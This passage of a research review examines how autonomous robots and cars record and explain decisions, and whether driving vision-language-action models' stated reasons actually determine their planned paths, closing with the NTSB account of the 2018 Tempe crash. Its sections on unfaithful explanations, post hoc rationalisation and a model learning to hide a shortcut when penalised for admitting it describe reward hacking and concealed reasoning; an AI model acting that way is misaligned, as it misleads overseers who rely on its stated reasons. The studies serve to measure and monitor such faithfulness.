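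The software also makes tampering detectable. It computes a fingerprint of each entry from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint, so if someone alters an old entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. Li tested the software on 103 recordings of a simulated humanoid robot. Replay reproduced the final state in every case, and the software detected all 412 errors that Li introduced. It needed 1.72% more storage than a plain log. Someone who replaced the whole log could still go undetected unless a trusted person had kept a copy of the last fingerprint. The prototype is slow because it rechecks the entire log before each new entry, and adding 500 updates one at a time took 52 seconds.

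These tests do not check whether the robot's beliefs were true, and Li does not claim that they do. The software would accurately preserve the robot's false belief that there was a pedestrian, along with a reference to the camera image that produced it. That record is still useful, because the investigator could open the image and see a shadow.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) goes further along the chain with TRACE, a framework that records each decision from the sensor to the action. For every detected object, TRACE stores which sensors contributed, how much each contributed, and which region of their data was used. It links these to the robot's beliefs, and stores the chosen action with the alternatives and the conditions that would have changed the choice. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. TRACE recorded a collision risk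 of 0.70. It also recorded that the robot would have slowed instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

Temel measures "evidence traceability", the share of a decision's factors that a documented chain connects to a sensor reading. TRACE scored 98.6% over 500 simulated decisions. But Temel had programmed the record-keeping to fail at chosen rates, for example by corrupting 3% of the evidence links, so the score largely reflects those rates. Temel estimated the competing methods' scores from their designs, without running them. Temel also reports 98.1% on another measure, whether the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale, but counts 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would make it 95.4%.

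The larger problem is that a false detection can have a perfect traceability score. If a robot detects a pedestrian who isn't there, and the record links that detection to a camera image, the detection is fully traceable. The measure is useful for finding gaps in a record, but a manufacturer could not cite it as evidence that its robots' decisions were right.

Storage limits how much anyone can keep. Temel estimates that each robot, making ten decisions a second, would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. Six months of records from 100,000 robots would exceed 30 petabytes, or 30 million gigabytes. Temel hopes compression will cut this to between 2 and 5 petabytes, but has not tested that at scale. The proposed compromise is to keep full detail for a day, and after that only for decisions flagged manually or automatically. If a passenger complained a week later about a needless stop, only a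 summary might be left.

### Components that answer for themselves

A record is hard to use if each component writes in its own format. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), an MIT doctoral thesis, the components of a simulated car translate their outputs into a shared set of simple statements and send these, with reasons, to a coordinator.

Gilpin's car has three parts: camera vision, lidar, and the systems that control braking, steering and power. A monitor checks each part's output against commonsense rules. In Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, for example, a person crossing the street passes the check, but a street light crossing it fails. If the parts' outputs conflict, a coordinator applies a fixed list of priorities, starting with the passenger's safety. It builds a tree of the conditions that must hold for the passenger to be safe and looks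 for reports that violate them.

Gilpin tried this on a simulation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A later section covers the investigation. In the simulation, the vision system kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", so its monitor marked it unreliable. The lidar detected a large moving object nearby. The coordinator classified this object as a threat, gave the lidar precedence and recommended that the car veer and slow down. A reader can trace that recommendation back to one lidar detection. However, Gilpin wrote the changing labels into the scenario based on the accident report. The test shows that the coordinator can resolve this conflict, but it is weak evidence that the system would have prevented the crash.

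A second test used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. In each frame, Gilpin gave half the objects a wrong label or a slightly wrong size and measured how well the system found the errors.

| How the system handled the monitors' reports | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reported every error that any monitor found | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
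| It always preferred the same component | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| It gave priority to threats to safety | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Comparing reasons therefore helped, at least with artificial errors. But someone has to write the rules. Gilpin defines a threat as something large, moving and close, so a pedestrian standing still in the lane is not a threat. Anyone who reads the tree can find this mistake. However, a phantom pedestrian would probably pass the vision monitor, because people do walk on roads. The survey *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) also points out that nobody tested with users whether the system's explanations were useful in practice, though Gilpin meant them mainly for the machine itself.

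*Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, EMAS workshop, 2024) proposes a way for people to question an autonomous system. In its opening example, an investigator asks a self-driving car why it didn't stop for a pedestrian. The car answers that another car was close behind and that it could not perform any other manoeuvre. She selects the second half of this answer and asks about it. After more questions, she learns that the image software had failed to classify the pedestrian as human because the packages he was carrying hid part of his body.

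In Winikoff's design, each component has its own recorder and explainer, suited to how it works. The investigator uses a single interface, which passes on her questions. Most importantly, an answer can link to another component. The explanations of belief-desire-intention agents in the previous section ended at the word "percept". With a link, the investigator could click on that word and continue into the perception software.

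Winikoff has not built the system and lists the obstacles to doing so. The interface must select which explainer to query, but the sensing, rule-following and planning components may all have contributed to one decision. Questions like "why didn't you swerve?" are even harder to answer, because the components may have no record of an option they never evaluated. The explainer might have to rerun the component to produce an answer. Someone must also decide in advance what each recorder will keep, and protect the records from tampering.

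### A driving system that records its sources

In *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) build part of this chain and test it on real driving data. Their system has separate detectors for camera, lidar and radar data, and a fourth that combines camera and lidar data. A coordination module matches detections of the same object and merges them into a single list, the "SceneSummary". Each entry records which sensors support it, how the software merged their reports and whether any doubt remains. A language model then recommends an action and must cite the entries that support each factual statement.

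In one street scene, the camera detector labelled the vehicle ahead a van and the lidar detector labelled it an SUV. The list gives it as a van but keeps both original labels, so a reader can see that the detectors disagreed. The list also includes a pedestrian whom only the camera detected, with a note that the radar missed her. The planner in the car that braked for a shadow lacked this kind of information.

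The provenance also improves the beliefs. The combined detector uses the same camera images and lidar scans as two of the other detectors, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence. When the records show that two reports share a source, the software merges them with a more cautious formula. If the car in the braking example counted one camera report twice, its probability of a pedestrian would rise from 0.197 to 0.75, and it would brake on the camera's evidence alone.

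On nuScenes, coordination cut duplicate entries from 25% to 0.7% and raised the sensors' agreement on objects' attributes from 75% to 98%. The system detected objects almost as accurately as the best method in the comparison. Where detectors disagreed about an object, the final entry was right in 91.7% of cases. Systems that used a language model to resolve the conflicting reports were right in less than 5%, though Liu and colleagues tested their own rebuilt versions of those systems.

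Before answering, the language model checks its draft against the SceneSummary and revises any statement that conflicts with it. On questions about nuScenes scenes, 93.2% of the final answers were consistent with the SceneSummary, but only 76.2% of the recommended actions were correct, so an explanation can agree with the SceneSummary and still support the wrong action. The check improved the explanations more than the decisions. Without it, average consistency across two datasets fell from 92.3% to 87.3%, while decision accuracy fell only from 74.7% to 74.0%.

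The check also can't reveal an error in the list. When someone asked what the car should do about a bicycle overtaking on the right, the system correctly replied that there was no bicycle in the SceneSummary and advised against avoiding "a non-existent target". It would presumably give the same advice if the sensors had missed a real bicycle. Liu and colleagues tested the system on recordings and did not let it drive a car. The provenance it records goes back to the sensors, but not to the images used to train the detectors.

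Another reason not to rely on a language model as the checker is that it may accept earlier mistakes. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied language models that trace faults through a chain of AI agents, each run by a different company. The models rarely blamed a step unless an earlier report had already done so, and they accepted a substantial fraction of mistaken accusations. A language-model coordinator could likewise repeat a component's wrong conclusion and make it look independently confirmed. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by making the model compare its claims with a structured list, and by using fixed formulas instead of a language model to merge the sensor data.

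### Where the chain should stop

Each reason for a decision can itself be questioned. The car inferred from its camera that a pedestrian was there. It relied on the camera because of the camera's tests, and the engineers trusted those tests because of the people who labelled the images. A chain of reasons must go on forever, return to its starting point or stop at something that has no further support. Philosophers call this the regress problem. A car can't store an endless chain, and a circular one is not well founded, so the chain has to stop.

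Doyle's system stops at premises, which it treats as true unconditionally. That is convenient for a program but not strict enough for an investigation, because a programmer can make anything a premise. TRACE stops at the sensor reading, which seems one step too early, because a lidar with dirt on its cover still produces readings, and they may be wrong.

A chain of justification can reasonably stop at a statement that someone can check without relying on the car, such as a workshop's calibration report, a published traffic rule, or a test that an outside laboratory could repeat. The 0.20 threshold expresses a value judgment, so its chain should end with a person who is answerable for the choice and has given reasons for it, which others may reject. Swartout's program did not get this far because it contained no reasons for the weights its developer had supplied.

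The car's makers have to keep the longest chain of justifications that anyone could reasonably need, even though most people will follow only the first link or two.

On Durán and Formanek's reliabilist view, evidence that the detector is reliable is enough, so the chain of justification doesn't have to include how the detector works internally. But how reliable the detector is depends on how its conditions are described (the generality problem), so the records must also show which conditions applied, such as a low sun.

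### From a belief to its training images

A detection also depends on the detector's training images, but this dependence is much harder to trace. Training adjusts millions of weights slightly for each batch of images, so no weight can be attributed to a particular image. Engineers can record which images they used, who labelled them and what instructions the labellers had. These records give the provenance of the whole detector, but they don't identify the images responsible for one detection.

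The direct way to find those images is to remove one, train the detector again and check whether it still reports a pedestrian in the shadow. With a million images, this would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If $L(x)$ is the network's error on the image in question and $L(z)$ its error on a training image, then giving $z$ slightly more weight in training changes $L(x)$ at a rate of about

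$$-\nabla L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights and $H$ describes how the average training error curves around the current weights. The estimate is large if the weight changes that would fit $z$ better would also strongly affect the result for $x$. The formula assumes that training has settled at a clear minimum. Deep networks often violate this assumption, and the estimates can then differ considerably from what retraining would show. Even two training runs on identical data can produce different detectors, because they start from different random weights.

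Testing one image at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose 400 training images show dark upright shapes at dusk, which labellers marked as pedestrians. Removing any one of them might lower the detector's confidence that the shadow is a pedestrian from 0.870 to 0.869, while removing all 400 might lower it to 0.30. To find this effect, the engineer has to guess which images to remove together.

If she finds the group of images and their labels are wrong, she can correct the labels. But even correct labels would not justify the belief that a pedestrian was on this street, because the images show other streets on other days. The images helped cause the belief, but the reason to trust it is the detector's performance on test images that engineers kept out of training, which is where the factor of 12 came from. Justifying a decision therefore depends more on tracing the chain to the test data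 than to the training data, which matter more for explaining and repairing a mistake.

Test data are also much easier to trace if engineers plan for it. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (Ortega, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers cannot add provenance to a finished dataset. The testing software has to record how they configure, run and process each test as they do it. For the camera, such a record would show whether the tests included low sun.

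### One network with no separate stages

Most of this requires a car designed with separate stages. The makers of an end-to-end network can still record the input images, the network's version and the path it produced. They can usually reproduce the decision, and they can edit the images to see which changes alter it.

Suppose such a network had learned to behave exactly like the car with the 0.20 threshold. An engineer could blank out the camera and then the radar, and discover that the network brakes only when it has both. But she would not find the prior or the threshold, because neither is stored as a single number in the network. She could ask whoever chose 0.20 for the modular car to defend it, but perhaps nobody deliberately chose the network's balance between hitting someone and braking needlessly. That balance comes from the training drives and from how heavily training penalised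 each error. She could estimate it by showing the network clearer and clearer pedestrians until it brakes, but the estimate might differ from street to street.

Nobody can withdraw a single belief from such a network either. When a truth maintenance system receives a report that the camera is dazzled, it withdraws the belief that the pedestrian is there, along with every belief that depends on it. The engineer could instead mask the part of the camera image that shows the pedestrian, but that would also remove anything else in that part of the image.

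Some designers make the driving system output a list of detected objects as well. The list might include "pedestrian, 25 metres", but the vehicle's path may not depend on that entry. The final stage of Motional's CW-Net acts only on the concepts the network reports, so an action can be traced back to a belief, but not from there to the belief's sources.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) considers a car that drives through a red light and then explains that the light was red and it should have stopped. The explanation is correct even though the action was wrong, and it could help engineers find a fault in the car's perception. But if the network could recognise the red light well enough to mention it, the fault may instead lie in how it chose the path. Without a list of detections to check, an engineer can't easily tell whether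 the network missed the light or recognised it and drove on.

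## Do the reasons that driving models state determine what they do?

A driving VLA model may write that it is slowing for a pedestrian and then plan a path that slows down. If the sentence is a true account of the decision, it gives a readable reason, which an end-to-end network otherwise lacks. A passenger who relies on it assumes that the pedestrian in the camera image led the model to state that reason, and that the stated reason helped determine the path. Researchers test these assumptions by changing the image or the text and measuring the effect on the model's later outputs.

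### How text can feed into the path or bypass it

Most of these models write a text $c$ about a scene $x$ and then generate a path $a$. The probability of a particular text and path is

$$p(c, a \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(a \mid c, x).$$

In the last term, the path can depend directly on the scene as well as on the text, so the formula allows a model to ignore $c$. Training may not prevent this, because the images and the car's recent motion often contain enough information to predict what a human driver did next. A network can then learn to predict the path from the scene and, separately, learn to write plausible text.

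In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that connect text and path in different ways. AutoVLA produces both as one sequence, with the path made up of "action tokens" that stand for physical movements. The network chooses each token after processing everything before it, including the text.

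NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence that names an action and its cause. A separate action expert then generates the path by diffusion, refining random numbers step by step. The action expert draws on the language network's internal state, which reflects the images as well as the sentence.

ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene. It then passes its planner a "planning token", a list of numbers that summarises the state of the language network. The planner does not receive the text of the answers.

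The text can also have no effect on the path the model plans. Manalu and colleagues considered testing the model OmniDrive, but its planning component does not take the reasoning as input, so no edit to the text could have changed the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers of 171 papers, identifies post hoc rationalisation as the core risk of models that describe a scene in words while a separate planner or action head produces the action.

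### Editing the stated reasons

To find out whether the text matters, Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed and replaced the text. Suppose a model writes that it will stop for a pedestrian on the crossing. They let it plan a path from that sentence, then planned again from an altered one. They made five kinds of change:

- **Deletion** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
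- **Swap** inserts a decision from another scene, such as accelerating to keep up with the car ahead.
- **Mistake** has a language model rewrite the decision so that it is wrong.
- **Negation** uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, so that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed.

Any change of wording might disturb the path slightly, even if the meaning stayed the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had the path planned from a paraphrase of the original text, and subtracted the paraphrase's effect. For an edit $T$, the effect of the changed meaning is

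$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}}),$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows the model's own text and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. For comparison, they blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from their published distances. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of driving recordings, from which they used 799 scenes and 349 events.

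| Model and recordings | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

AutoVLA and ORION are affected more by removing their text than by changing its meaning. Putting the wrong decision in ORION's text moved its path no further than paraphrasing the text did. Alpamayo-1.5 is affected more by changes in meaning. Deleting its sentence had no more effect than rewording it, so the model can evidently plan much the same path without a stated reason. But a misleading sentence did divert it, and all three changes of content had a clear effect.

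Giving Alpamayo-1.5 the mistaken decisions had the largest effect of any change in content. It moved the model's path by an average of 0.64 metres, which was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The end of the path moved by 2.09 metres, about 22.6% of the corresponding camera effect.

Blanking the cameras is a severe disturbance, so an effect that is a small percentage of it isn't necessarily small. It would be better to compare the effect of an edit with the change that the new text required. Alpamayo-1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead. A car that keeps driving at 10 m/s covers 64 metres in that time, while one that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after about 17. If a model fully followed an edit that replaced "stop" with "keep your speed", the end of its path would move by 47 metres. Replacing a nudge to the left with a nudge to the right would require a change of only two or three metres. A two-metre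 change would mean that the model had almost completely followed the second edit but had barely followed the first, and the published averages combine both kinds of edit.

An edited sentence also contradicts the images. A car that relied on its cameras would be safer than one that acted on a false statement that the road was clear. The weak effects of the edits are therefore a reason to doubt that the text explains the models' decisions, but they do not show that the models drive badly.

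If changing only the text leaves the model's path unchanged, that doesn't prove the original text played no part. The images and the text may each have been enough to make the model brake, just as a car with two sensors may brake when only one of them detects an obstacle.

### Removing objects from the images

Manalu and colleagues then left the text unchanged and removed from the camera images an object that the model had named as relevant, such as a stopped truck. They marked the object in every camera view and used image-editing software to fill in the background. Five people rated three image-editing programs, and the highest-rated one averaged 4.61 out of 5, partly because it also removed shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded any scene that still showed traces of the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164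 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

When the models ran again on the edited images, their new text never treated the missing object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the objects these models name come from the images.

The planned path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. Without the truck, it stated that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path as before. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the cases by hand and report such mismatches, but not how often they occur.

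### When a nudge to the left ends on the right

In a further test, Manalu and colleagues changed nothing and checked whether each model's path went in the direction given in its text. For every scene where the text gave a definite left or right direction, they checked which side of the car's starting direction the path ended on.

| Model | Recordings | Scenes where the path ended on the stated side |
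|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 |

The Alpamayo models do about as well as a coin toss would, but the endpoint is a poor test of a brief sideways movement. A car that moves a metre to the left to pass a parked van may have returned to the middle of its lane before the path ends. A bend in the road can also hide the movement. On a gentle curve with a radius of 500 metres, a car that follows its lane for 60 metres ends up 3.6 metres to one side of its original heading, which is enough to hide a one-metre nudge the other way.

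*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo-1.5 stated that it would nudge left because a rubbish bin stuck out into its lane. The car did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The endpoint test would still count this as a contradiction, because the lane curved right and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

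The endpoint test works better for AutoVLA than for Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA's paths for "left" and "right" typically ended 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns. For Alpamayo-1.5, the typical difference was only 0.01 metres, so the figure of 71 in 155 is not a reliable measure of how often it contradicts itself.

Yu and colleagues ran a much fairer test, in which people judged the model's plans with the road layout and video in view. Of 100 plans whose stated reasons were sound, 74 matched the text and 26 did not. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the sample included many cases of keeping to a lane or following another car, which are easier to carry out as stated than a lane change.

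### Causal questions and planned paths

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models understand what causes a car to act, and whether that understanding carries over into their driving. Suppose a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The green light is an active cause, because the car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is "dormant", since she would matter if she stepped into the road, and the parked car is a distractor.

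The researchers labelled objects in this way in 850 scenes from nuScenes and wrote 7,285 questions about them. Some ask what would happen if the light turned red, or whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. A language model drafted the labels, and human reviewers then corrected 46% of the scenes. A later check of 365 questions found three errors.

The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest with 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%, and four driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5 with 36.9%. The scores partly reflect how well a model follows formatting instructions, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if their software couldn't read it. ORION scored zero on every multiple-choice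 question, apparently for this reason.

Chembu and colleagues also compared each model's planned paths with the recorded drives. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan more accurate paths (the correlation was about −0.1). With only 13 models, this result is compatible with a correlation anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also cannot show whether the text influences the path within any one of them, because a model that reasons badly might still follow its reasoning exactly.

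For 1,000 of the questions, the researchers also asked the models to plan a path for the altered scene. ORION produced essentially its original path 98.7% of the time. WiseAD adapted its path sensibly in 48.7% of cases, more than twice as often as any other driving model, although it had scored below chance on the questions. The cameras still showed the original scene, so a model that kept to its path may have been following the images instead of the hypothetical change.

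### Why two studies disagree about Alpamayo-1.5

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning text of Alpamayo-1.5 and found that this had no measurable effect on the path it planned. They concluded that the part of the model that plans the path never uses the text. Manalu and colleagues found a clear effect in the same model, so the designs of the two studies need to be compared.

| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
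|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Events from a set of 349, with three random seeds | One nuScenes scene |
| New text | Edits to the model's own sentence | Five prepared sentences, such as one ordering an emergency stop |
| Control | A paraphrase with the same meaning | The path from the unaltered model |
| Measure | Average movement in metres | Whether the paths visibly spread apart |
| Effect on Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.48 to 0.64 metres | None |

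The number of scenes probably matters most. If the text noticeably changed the path in one scene out of five, a test of a single scene would have an 80% chance of finding no effect. In the scene that Chembu and colleagues chose, the car was accelerating straight ahead through a green light at an open junction, so the images alone may have largely determined the path. They present the test as an example rather than a survey. The recordings also differ. Unlike nuScenes, PhysicalAI-AV supplies images in the format for which NVIDIA built the Alpamayo models.

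Chembu and colleagues hid the images and the car's recent motion to test whether strong visual evidence was masking the text's influence. Another driving model, OpenREAD, then began to follow the injected text, but Alpamayo-1.5 still produced the same path for every sentence. Its action expert may ignore text, or the injected sentences may never have reached the action expert in this set-up. Manalu and colleagues checked for such problems by feeding each model its own unedited text through the same procedure.

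Another result from Chembu and colleagues makes it harder to believe that stated reasons have no influence. When they described an altered scene to Alpamayo-1.5 in the prompt, its path stayed the same in only 34% of cases. Some of the changes may have been random, since diffusion starts from random numbers, and only 16.8% of the paths changed sensibly. But text of some kind seems to have affected what the model did.

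*VLADriveBench* (2026) supports Manalu and colleagues. It tests ORION and two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator, checking whether the stated intention matches the action and whether changing the text changes the action. ORION's text usually matched its actions but did not influence them, while Alpamayo-1.5's text matched less well but did influence its actions. The combined evidence suggests that the text modestly influences Alpamayo-1.5's path in some scenes, but not in the single scene in CausalDriveBench.

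### Taking the reasons from a planner's record

The training data may be one cause of the weak connection. People or language models usually write the reasons afterwards, by looking at a recorded drive and suggesting why the driver acted, so the model learns from rationalisations.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, take the reasons from the software that made the decision. They run three conventional rule-based planners in simulation and, as each one works, record the rules in force, the manoeuvres it considered, the safety checks, the scores and the final choice. Another program turns this record into text with four parts: the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision. They then train a driving VLA model on both the text and the path. The method resembles that of XPLAIN, the medical program that kept a record of how it derived its own rules.

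Compared with training without reasons, training with detailed reasons reduced the average error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres with three cameras, and from 0.54 to 0.26 metres with eight. The share of paths that missed by more than a set threshold fell from 8.3% to 6.4% with three cameras, and from 10.1% to 6.0% with eight. Training with shorter reasons, which listed what the planner decided but not how it rejected the alternatives, gave most of the improvement.

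Gao and colleagues argue that this ties the reasoning to the motion "by construction". That is true of the planner that produced the examples, but a network that learns to imitate it may still learn the text and the path separately. The main experiments measure the path's accuracy, not whether the path changes when someone edits the reasoning. They also took place entirely in simulation, with target paths from the same planners.

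### Rewarding agreement during training

Developers can also reward a model when its text and path agree. NVIDIA used such a reward in developing the Alpamayo models. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that checking only the last step is too weak, because a model could invent a pedestrian and then brake for her. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links in each plan:

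1. from the image to the description of the scene
2. from the description to the justification
3. from the justification to the chosen manoeuvre
4. from the manoeuvre to the path
5. from the justification to the path

Pinocchio learned from examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its balanced accuracy on new examples was 87%. Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model to earn a high score from Pinocchio while staying close to the path a human driver took. They trained it on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All five links held in 61.4% of its plans, compared with 43.4% for a model trained on path accuracy alone and 57.5% for one whose reward compared its reasoning with an expert's. The model trained with Pinocchio had a path error about 4% higher than the model trained on path accuracy alone.

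Gemini also judged these final results, so some of the improvement may come from learning Gemini's preferences. Four human annotators had checked a sample of Gemini's labels, and the majority agreed with 87% to 95% of them.

The researchers expected faithful reasoning to help most with rare dangers. They added fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 images and tested whether each model both recognised the danger and planned a suitable response. Their model did both in about five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in about three (4.6%), a difference of about two scenes that the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement.

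Rewarding consistency may also discourage correct reasoning. On CausalDriveBench, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower than a general-purpose model from the same Cosmos-Reason family as its language network. OpenREAD, whose reward graded answers to questions independently of the path, lost only 2.3 points. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the Alpamayo reward discourages any reasoning that doesn't fit ordinary driving, even when the reasoning is correct. This remains a hypothesis, because they compared only three models with different rewards and retrained none of them.

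### Treating a stated decision as a commitment

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) makes the path depend more directly on the stated decision. The model chooses one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. A lookup table converts the decision and target into a code that goes to the planner. The planner still receives other information about the scene, so the researchers also had to prevent it from planning without the code.

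They did this with counterfactual examples. For example, if a recorded driver slowed down, they calculated the paths the car would have taken by keeping speed or stopping, and removed any that caused a collision or broke a traffic rule. The planner then had to learn several paths for the same images, and could use only the stated decision to choose between them.

On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision disagreed with its planned path in 1.8% of frames. The figure was 83.5% for MindDrive, the earlier model it is based on, though on a larger set of routes. When the researchers forced Commit2Drive to make a different decision, its path followed that decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Training Commit2Drive without the counterfactual examples raised disagreement from 2% to 25%, more than removing any other part of the method did.

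A mismatch between what a driving model states and what it does matters for safety. In one simulated scene, MindDrive repeatedly stated that it was keeping a slow or moderate speed while its planned speeds increased, and it hit a pedestrian.

Even with Commit2Drive, the car's actual motion differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The car keeps making new plans, so it may replace a plan to stop before it has stopped. The commitment covers only speed, and it states what the car will do, not why. Forcing a decision shows that the path depends on the decision, but not that the decision depended on the stated reason, such as a pedestrian.

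### Checking each plan as the car drives

Engineers can compare a driving model's stated reason with its planned path before the car acts, instead of retraining the model. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that does this for Alpamayo-1.5. It uses a language model to score how well the stated reason matches a numerical description of the path.

The monitor worked much better when the description included the car's position relative to its lane, for the same reason that the endpoint test is misleading. People found 26 mismatches in the sample of 100 plans with sound reasons. The best version of the monitor, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, detected 21 of these and raised 4 false alarms. Given only the raw path, the same judge detected 18 and raised 15 false alarms.

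Mismatches were a useful warning of danger. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The best monitor flagged all seven, but 18 of its 25 alarms were for safe paths. A car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily, and it would not brake for the two unsafe paths that matched.

The monitor also depends on the stated reason being sound, and people had removed the unsound reasons before this test. They rejected 50 of the original 150 texts, 43 of which made claims about the scene that the images did not support, such as describing a vehicle as ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 52 texts about following another car, 40 were sound, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. A car on the road would need an automatic way to reject unsound reasons before comparing the rest with the path.

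### Whether consistency amounts to faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues prove that, given a perfect judge, a strictly faithful model will pass every check of whether its path is consistent with its text. They define a strictly faithful model as one in which the scene can affect the path only through the text, so that $p(a \mid c, x)$ reduces to $p(a \mid c)$. If such a model's text calls for a right turn, the path has to turn right. A model that fails a check is therefore not strictly faithful, but a model that passes may also be unfaithful, because it could write a matching text while calculating its path in some other way.

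In the experiments, AutoVLA went in its stated direction in 93% of the DriveLM scenes, yet changing the meaning of its text moved the path by at most 8.3% of the camera effect on the same recordings. The match may come from the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without the word affecting the path. In *VLADriveBench*, ORION's text also matched its path but had little influence on it.

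Alpamayo-1.5 shows that a text can also influence a path without matching it. Alpamayo-1.5 falls well short of Foutter and colleagues' strict definition, but faithfulness is a matter of degree, and the text may still be one of several influences on the path. AutoVLA's explanations rank above Alpamayo-1.5's on consistency, but below them on how much changing the content affects the path.

Stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful requires changing the model's input and, separately, the explanation itself. If a model writes that it is braking for a pedestrian, removing her from the images should change the text, and changing the text should change the path. Commit2Drive comes closest to passing the second test, though only for decisions about speed. No model has yet passed both tests convincingly.

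Training for consistency can also make the text less informative, because a model can earn the reward by changing its text to suit a bad path. Similarly, a language model penalised for saying that it is taking a shortcut can learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. A car maker that rewards agreement between text and path should therefore keep some tests out of training, such as editing the text or removing the object it names.

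## What have crash and incident investigations been able to trace?

Crash investigators can't rerun a crash the way researchers can rerun a driving model on an altered image, so they depend on what the car and its makers recorded. Four American cases, two of them still under investigation in early 2026, show how much investigators have been able to learn from those records.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

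On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 44 mph and hit her at 39 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to intervene in emergencies.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, took 20 months to complete its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes how the software labelled the pedestrian and where it predicted she would go.

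| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
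| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

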